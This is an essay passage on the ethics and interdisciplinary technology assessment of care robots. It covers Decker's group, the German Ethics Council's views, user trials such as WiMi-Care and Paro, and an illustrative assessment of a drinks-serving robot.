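The 2001 study distinguishes three levels of autonomy, which Decker repeated in 2017. Technical autonomy means that a machine controls its own movements within a certain range. Personal autonomy is the ability of persons to form attitudes and act for reasons. Ideal autonomy means that moral self-determination alone governs a person's actions. Robots have only technical autonomy, but this does not settle the question of liability, since a company has no personal autonomy either. For this reason, Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann give the philosophical debate about autonomy a marginal role at best in questions of liability, although the debate is central in ethics.

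### The patient as an end

Decker (2008), in *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection*, bases his assessment of robots in the care of old or infirm people on Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity. The formula requires people to treat humanity in any person "always at the same time as an end". Decker regards robots, by contrast, primarily as means to human ends. He adds that technology assessment considers both general duties and consequences. A cheap and reliable care robot may therefore have good consequences and still violate a duty.

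In Decker's quotation, the formula continues "and never as a means", but Kant wrote *niemals bloß als Mittel*, "never *merely* as a means". The omission matters because Kant allows people to use each other as a means, as long as each also respects the other as a person with purposes of their own. Patients, for example, use nurses as a means of getting out of bed, and nurses use patients as a means of earning a living.

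The 2001 study contains a recommendation on who controls the robot that follows the same idea. One can set out its reasoning in five steps:

1. In dealing with robots, only persons should set the ends.
2. Whoever divides decisions between people and robots must therefore not turn a person into an instrument.
3. People can take responsibility for a robot only if they can understand, predict and influence what it does.
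4. If a robot gets room for decisions of its own, the people affected must know about it and must agree, expressly or tacitly.
5. In medical treatment and care, a refusal works as a veto.

A separate recommendation holds that only humans should provide care to other humans in a responsible manner. Replacing human carers with robots would treat the people they care for as objects. Robots should therefore serve only as tools or technical assistants, for example to help people remain independent at home.

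The first step is easy to accept for current robots. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) also states that a learning robot can find new means to a goal but cannot responsibly choose the goal, and that only persons bear moral responsibility. A robot therefore cannot violate Kant's formula, but the people who develop it, buy it or assign it to a patient can.

Decker and colleagues ask when a robot may act without instructions, and when it may correct what it classifies as a human mistake. A robot that takes a second dose of medicine from a patient's hand serves her goal of staying healthy, but it also overrides her action.

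The care recommendation is less secure because it assumes that patients want human carers. The German Ethics Council notes that some people would rather live with technical aids than depend on others, and that patients may be relieved not to need a carer close by during intimate hygiene. In a German survey cited by the Council, three quarters of respondents approved of a fully developed robot reminding people to take medicine, eat or drink, 65% approved of one helping after a fall, and about half approved of one helping people go to the toilet. If a woman prefers to be washed by a robot, respect for her ends is a reason to use one. Under the 2001 recommendations, she may refuse a robot but has no matching right to refuse a human carer.

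### Patients who cannot refuse

The veto works best for a patient who understands what a robot is and can say no. Many people in care have dementia, so the veto may not protect those who need it most. Allowing tacit agreement makes this worse, because a resident who does not understand the robot may keep silent, and the home could count her silence as consent.

The German Ethics Council's partial answer is that the patient and the carer should normally decide together, with the patient having the final say. If the patient cannot give informed consent, relatives, nursing staff and doctors should help establish what she would presumably want and how she feels about the robot. This preserves the purpose of the veto, but it gives the decision to people with interests of their own. The nurse may be short of time, and the family may care more about safety than the patient does.

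Behaviour also provides some evidence. According to the Council, people with advanced dementia in one study watched a robot dog and talked about it or to it, but hesitated to touch it. A carer who saw this could leave the dog in the room without putting it on anyone's lap. Reactions to a toy are easier to interpret than reactions to a monitoring system, which a resident may not notice.

The veto may also give a competent patient little protection. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann ask how far the law should respect a refusal if robots would relieve the public health system. Even if the state forces no one, a patient who can choose only between a robot and a long wait for a nurse has little real choice. A veto therefore protects patients only if the care home keeps enough staff to offer an alternative.

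### Caring and acting as if

Saying that a robot replaces a person assumes that one can tell when the two have done the same thing. Decker and colleagues consider this a separate philosophical problem, because the answer depends on how one describes the action. If the action is moving a patient from bed to wheelchair, a lifting robot can replace the nurse. The German Ethics Council says the transfer also has a social and emotional side, in which the nurse explains what is happening and calms the patient. Under this description, the robot performs only part of the action.

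Similarly, Decker and colleagues hold that a machine takes on a human role only in an "as-if" mode, so verbs such as "care", "understand" and "want" apply to it only metaphorically. They want philosophers to clarify the logic of such comparisons before answering the ethical questions. The German Ethics Council avoids the term "nursing robot" because it could suggest that robots are the equals of human nurses. Sorell and Draper (2014) instead consider what a companion robot would have to add to its mere presence to produce care.

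The Council reports studies in which the robot seal Paro and the robot dog Aibo lifted the mood and reduced the stress of people with dementia. These findings give some support to the view that only the effect on the patient matters. Critics object that such robots infantilise old people and feign a relationship. The same robot may reduce a patient's stress and still be open to this objection, because a measured drop in stress does not show what the patient believes about the robot.

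The metaphor may also change how people treat the machine. *ITA-Monitoring „Serviceroboter in Pflegearrangements“* (Decker, Krings, Böhle and colleagues, 2012) discusses home robots that adapt to one person and simulate feelings. Users may come to attribute a kind of consciousness to such a robot. Decker's 2008 argument starts by assessing the robot purely as a means to an end, and that would then no longer be enough. An assessor would have to consider, for example, what happens to an owner who has become attached to the robot when the care service takes it away, though this doesn't mean that the robot would have feelings or rights.

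Decker and colleagues also ask what picture of the human being a design assumes, which is usually left unstated. They give no worked example, but the German Ethics Council's account of care suggests one. A robot that spoons food into a patient's mouth assumes that she lacks an ability, while one that steadies her hand assumes that she can keep or regain it. The Council warns that taking over as many of people's activities as possible makes it harder for them to recover their independence. The robot that spoons the food might still feed the patient faster and score better on a technical checklist.

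### Robots and human contact

Robert and Linda Sparrow argue in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that almost every task in the care of older people also meets social and emotional needs, which robots cannot meet. They think even a robot that only cleans would probably do harm, because a care sector under financial pressure would use it to cut staff, leaving residents with less human contact. They consider it unethical to substitute robots for genuine social interaction. Decker and colleagues cite the paper when they say that a society short of carers might find care robots desirable, but they do not discuss its objections.

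The German Ethics Council shares much of this concern. It wants robots to complement nursing staff and never replace them, and demands that robots remain part of relationships between people. But it is more hopeful about the result, because a nurse who no longer has to lift a patient can pay more attention to talking with him. The Council also expects technical aids to relieve relatives who care for someone at home and whose exhaustion can lead them to lose control.

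The Sparrows and the Council disagree largely about what will happen to the time a robot saves. The Sparrows expect employers to use it to cut costs, whereas the Council hopes that nurses can spend it with patients. The outcome depends on budgets and staffing rules rather than on the robot itself. The Council therefore assigns responsibility to care homes, developers and health policymakers as well as to individual carers.

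Vallor argues in *Carebots and caregivers* that the debate has neglected the moral value that caring may have for carers, an objection that does not depend on how patients fare. A son who looks after his mother may become more patient or attentive, and he would lose this chance if a robot took over. An assessment that measures only the service the mother receives leaves out this loss, which has to be weighed against the exhaustion that the Council describes.

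## Combining the answers and testing them in one setting

Five separate expert opinions are not much use to a care home, so Decker and colleagues planned to work out as a group how the answers affect each other and what the home or the legislator should do. They also planned to publish a joint report.

### From seed texts to recommendations

The group worked under the European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, a German institute for technology assessment. In *Interdisziplinäre Zusammenarbeit in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, Decker (2010) explains the academy's method using the 2001 robotics study as an example. Combining his explanation with the group's own plans gives six steps.

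1. **Choose disciplines by the research question.** The organisers break the problem down into questions and invite the disciplines that can answer them. Ten experts are about the most a real discussion can take, so disciplines of lesser relevance play a smaller part. In 2001 an AI researcher was a full member, an expert on comparative law wrote a supplementary study, and neuroprosthetics came up only in individual sessions. This step guards against missing an important side of the problem, which good work later can hardly make up for.
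2. **Write seed texts.** Each expert writes a paper from their own discipline, and the group agrees on its terms. "Autonomy", for example, means different things to engineers and lawyers. The separate papers keep each contribution up to the standards of its field, and the shared terms prevent misunderstandings.
3. **Question each other.** A lawyer may ask whether a robot is more like a thing, an animal or an assistant. The engineer then has to describe the machine in a way that lets the lawyer classify it. This prevents one discipline from relying on false assumptions about another.
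4. **Revise the texts.** The authors answer the questions in their next version, so that the discussion changes the arguments themselves.
5. **Bring in outside experts.** They check whether the member from their own discipline asked the others the right questions and gave sensible answers. All disciplines have to be in the room, because a reviewer who reads only one text cannot judge this. Where a discipline is divided, Decker also wants to invite opponents, since one can find a counter-opinion to almost any expert opinion. The 2011 group held its review meeting in July 2012.
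6. **Write the joint report.** The group arranges the arguments in chains that lead to recommendations. Readers can then see why the experts recommend something and which argument they would have to refute.

The 2001 recommendation on who controls the robot is such a chain. Its ban on using people merely as means comes from ethics, while its requirement that people be able to understand and influence the robot concerns both engineers and lawyers. The patient's veto involves economics, because allowing refusals costs money. Decker admits that not all the recommendations combine the disciplines this closely.

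The first step is probably the weakest. The outside experts come from the same disciplines as the members, so they are good at finding a poor economic argument but may not notice that a discipline is missing. The 2011 group had no nursing scientist, although care was one of its main examples.

The group first expected its results in January 2013 and later in summer 2013, but the joint report does not seem to have appeared. KIT's undated project page lists the intended readers (researchers, politicians and the interested public) but no publication. Three of the seven authors returned to the subject in 2016 with a paper they described as preparation for studies of individual cases. The group published some of its seed texts in 2012, namely the papers by Ott, Fischer and the two lawyers. These show how the disciplines prepared their arguments, but not how the group would have settled a conflict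 between disciplines.

### How people reacted to robots

The group planned no user studies of its own, but others had already done some. The German project WiMi-Care (2008–2011), for example, tested two robots in a care home for 14 days. A driverless vehicle transported goods, and Care-O-bot 3, an assistant robot from Fraunhofer IPA, offered residents water.

Diego Compagna, one of the outside experts at the July 2012 meeting, evaluated the trial with colleagues. They concluded that the vehicle could greatly relieve the staff. Residents let Care-O-bot speak to them and took the glass. Those whose dementia was not severe got on with it especially well and were not afraid to touch it. But in interviews, the residents never commented seriously on whether they wanted such technology in their home. Compagna and his colleagues saw a problem in bringing in a machine for such a short time. A resident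 who gladly takes a glass from a robot once may not want the robot there every day.

At the University of Auckland, a talking robot called Charles measured the blood pressure of nearly 60 people, explaining how to put on the cuff and telling them the result. One group was aged 45 to 65 and the other was older. Men were significantly more positive towards robots than women. The older group had less experience with computers but similar attitudes towards robots, which is some evidence against the assumption that old people reject robots because of their age. However, a single measurement is a much smaller intrusion than a robot in one's home.

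Auckland researchers also asked 30 residents and 30 staff of a retirement home what a robot should do, without showing them one. Residents gave priority to calls to the doctor, reminders to take medicine and help getting out of chairs. Staff wanted reminders about the daily routine and drinking water, and a robot to escort residents to meals. The survey was small and concerned imaginary robots, but the answers complicate the common focus on "the human user or worker", because users and workers may want different robots and an assessor therefore has to ask both.

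Later trials lasted longer. In the Hobbit project, 16 people over 75 lived with an autonomous robot in their own homes for several weeks. Markus Bajones and colleagues (2019) report that all of them used it daily and thought most of its functions worked well. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested the robot seal Paro for ten weeks with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some received Paro, some the same seal switched off, and the rest their usual care. Video recordings showed that Paro improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care. Its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that people engaged with it more.

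This trial is useful because the switched-off seal separates the robot's effect from that of a soft toy and some attention. For a drinks robot, the equivalent would be a jug of water on the table.

### Should a service robot look human?

Decker and colleagues give several reasons why a human shape might help a robot. The robot can use stairs and doorways and read signs at eye level. Its shape also encourages people to interact with it, and it can learn more easily by imitating them. An even closer likeness might support friendliness and other social skills.

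According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, the more humanlike a robot looks, the more people like it, until it looks almost but not quite human and suddenly seems eerie. A humanlike design meant to help people cooperate with the robot could therefore put them off.

The findings available in 2012 were mixed. The residents and staff in the Auckland survey preferred a silver robot about 1.30 metres tall, with a head, arms and legs. In other studies, most people preferred robots that did not look human, and small ones without a face. Sibylle Meyer's 2011 German study found that older people were most willing to accept robots with one limited job, such as vacuuming, and less willing to accept humanoid household robots for complex tasks.

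None of this tests the uncanny valley directly, since nobody would mistake a small silver robot for a person. Meyer's result also doesn't show whether people disliked the human shape or the idea of a machine doing so many things in their home. And people may not benefit most from the robot they like best. In a 2002 experiment by Jennifer Goetz and Sara Kiesler, people preferred a funny robot as an exercise coach but exercised better with a serious one.

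Another risk is that people easily overestimate a humanoid robot that speaks and moves well, as Decker (2022) notes in *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen*, a review of three books on robots. He also reports that Japanese developers have turned from humanoid and animal-like care robots towards better wheelchairs and beds, partly because users did not accept the earlier machines. The practical case for a human shape is stronger than the social one, but tasks such as opening doors require only suitable arms and height, not a face.

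### A drinks robot from every perspective

The following assessment is invented to show how the questions would apply to Care-O-bot's drinks service. Neither Decker's group nor the WiMi-Care team carried it out.

| Perspective | Question | What a glass taken from the robot leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Does the right person get a drink? | How much residents drink and how often the robot fails |
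| **Economic** | Does it save more work than it causes? | Time for refilling, cleaning and repairs |
| **Work** | What is left for the carers? | Whether they still notice that someone is unwell |
| **Legal** | Who is liable if a resident chokes? | Which health data the robot needs |
| **Ethical** | Can residents refuse? | Whether taking the glass means agreeing to the robot |
| **Philosophical** | Is handing over a glass the same as caring? | What residents think the robot is doing |

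Suppose the home has 30 residents and carers offer each of them a drink five times a day. Each offer takes a minute, so the carers spend 150 minutes a day on this. The robot can serve 20 of the residents, so it saves 100 minutes. Refilling it and freeing it when it gets stuck takes 40 minutes, so the home gains one hour a day. At €25 an hour, this is worth about €9,100 a year, which is the most the home could pay for the robot each year without losing money.

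Experts from the other disciplines would object to this calculation. In the minute that the economist counts as saved, a carer might have noticed that a resident was confused or had trouble swallowing. The lawyer wants the robot to recognise residents who could choke on water, which means storing health data and identifying faces. But both the lawyer and the ethicist would rather it collected as little data as possible. A persistent robot might get residents to drink more, but it would also pressure people who find it hard to say no.

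The group might recommend that the robot serve drinks only at the three daily meals, when a carer is in the dining room anyway and can step in. Residents with swallowing problems could sit at a table that the robot does not serve, so it would not need to recognise anyone, which solves most of the data problem. But the robot would then save only 60 minutes and still need perhaps 40 minutes of attention, so its value would fall to about €3,000 a year. The ethicist may add that the seating plan reveals to everyone in the room which residents have trouble swallowing. The engineer and the economist would then have to reconsider their answers, which is the purpose of the mutual questioning.

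WiMi-Care's finding that residents accepted the glass is not enough to settle any of these points. The home would need several months of records that include residents with severe dementia and show how much people drank, how often they refused, how often the robot broke down and how much staff time it took. It would also have to compare the robot with the jug on the table.

### Why there is no general verdict on service robots

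In 2012 the group still aimed to assess service robotics in general, using case studies only as illustrations. Four years later, Decker, Fischer and Ott came to the "possibly disillusioning conclusion" that neither economics nor the study of work supports general statements about service robots, and that "a contextual analysis is imperative".

Their argument starts from the labour market, where a robot's effect depends on whether it replaces workers or complements them. Services also differ in what counts as quality, how far the surroundings can be standardised, how people operate the robot and how well trained the staff are. Even a category such as "care" is too broad, because a robot that brings drinks and one that lifts people out of bed have different risks, costs and users, though they may work in the same corridor.

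This changes the 2011 aim considerably. The questions and the procedure for combining the answers remain general, but the group would have to answer the questions again for each kind of robot and setting. The three authors therefore expect case studies of different robots instead of one assessment of the whole field. These could still lead to advice on designing a particular interface or on liability for a service that a person and a robot provide together.

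The argument is convincing for jobs, costs and acceptance. It is less convincing for law, because a parliament cannot pass a separate act for every robot. Some rules, such as a right to refuse a robot in care, may also be justified without knowing how well a particular machine works. Decker, Fischer and Ott also give no rule for deciding how similar two settings must be before the results from one apply to the other. Without such a rule, the number of necessary studies is almost unlimited.

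### Experts, users and needs

A common objection to expert-based assessment is that researchers speak for people they have not asked. Decker concedes that the academy's procedure has no participatory elements, but replies that it can come before a participatory process or form part of one. Experts who have already sorted out their disagreements would then take up less of the citizens' time, and one could learn from any differences between the experts' recommendations and the citizens'. Decker and colleagues also say that empirical studies of acceptance could extend their approach.

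This reply works if users are involved early enough. Once experts have chosen the robot, the disciplines and the questions, users can do little more than comment on the result. The Auckland survey strengthens the objection, since even the staff who saw the residents every day had different priorities from them. But the WiMi-Care interviews show that just asking people may not produce an answer.

Another objection is that the assessment starts with an available technology and looks for a use for it. Krings and colleagues, including Decker himself, make this criticism in a study that questions the usual argument that an ageing population will need care robots. They point out that the number of people in care also depends on how healthy old people are, and cite projections for Germany in 2050 of between 3.3 and 4.4 million. (The country already counted about 5.7 million at the end of 2023, partly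 because a 2017 reform had widened the definition.) The number also does not determine who will provide the care, since relatives and other informal carers met about two thirds of the need. More flexible working hours or new forms of housing might help as much as a robot. The study also criticises acceptance research for aiming mainly to win people's approval.

Sales suggest that this criticism is partly right. Kehl (2018), in *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik*, reports that only about 50 German care homes used Paro, while similarly advanced vacuum cleaning robots sold in the millions. Technical difficulty alone therefore cannot explain why care robots sell so badly. An armless version of Care-O-bot did come into use, but as a guide for customers in electronics shops.

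Demand-oriented development reverses the order. In the version Kehl describes, researchers first observe and interview people in care and those around them, without deciding on a device. They then develop scenarios with the users and check whether each new version still meets the original need. In 2015, Nora Weinberger and Decker argued for this approach in work on technical support for people with dementia. The approach belongs to constructive technology assessment, which is meant to influence a technology while engineers are still developing it.

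Kehl counts WiMi-Care among the first projects of this kind, although it tested a robot that Fraunhofer IPA had been developing since the 1990s. He also points out that a need is an empirical fact and does not show what people ought to do. For example, a care home may need to cut costs, and a robot could meet this need but leave the residents worse off. Developers who start from demand must therefore still ask the ethical and legal questions of 2011, but they ask them after finding out what people need.

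### Bringing the disciplines into design

Integrative Social Robotics, which Johanna Seibt and colleagues developed at Aarhus University, goes further by including the disciplines in the design team. It has five principles. Developers design an interaction rather than an object, and all relevant disciplines take part from the beginning. The team describes the interaction from the perspectives of the people involved, fits it to its context, and lets values guide the design. The last principle includes the rule that social robots may do only what humans should do but cannot.

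Decker asks whether a robot can and should replace a person, whereas this rule excludes most replacement from the start. It would exclude Care-O-bot's drinks service, because carers can offer water. The home might answer that its present staff cannot do so often enough. But if a staff shortage counts as inability, an employer could justify almost any robot by not hiring people.

*Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On* describes how an interdisciplinary team applied the five principles to three uses of robots in a Danish care home. The team added the principles to an existing user-centred design process and used them only briefly. The exercise can therefore show which questions the principles raise, but little about whether they lead to better robots. A design team can change a robot while changes are still inexpensive, which Decker's group could not. But a design team also has a reason to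 finish the robot, so an independent group may find it easier to advise against building one.

Decker's later view is closer to that of his critics than the 2011 plan was. In his 2022 essay, he again holds that autonomous and learning machines can be judged only in a specific context, but he pays much more attention to what nurses do. Good care depends on understanding the individual patient, and he reports that what engineers offer does not match what care needs. He partly blames research funding, because calls for proposals often name service robots as the solution in advance.

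Participation then has narrow limits. If the researchers have already promised a robot arm on a care bed in their grant application, nurses and patients can suggest changes to the arm, but they can no longer ask for a different robot or a solution without one. As Decker points out, such a project may succeed technically and still not produce what would have helped.
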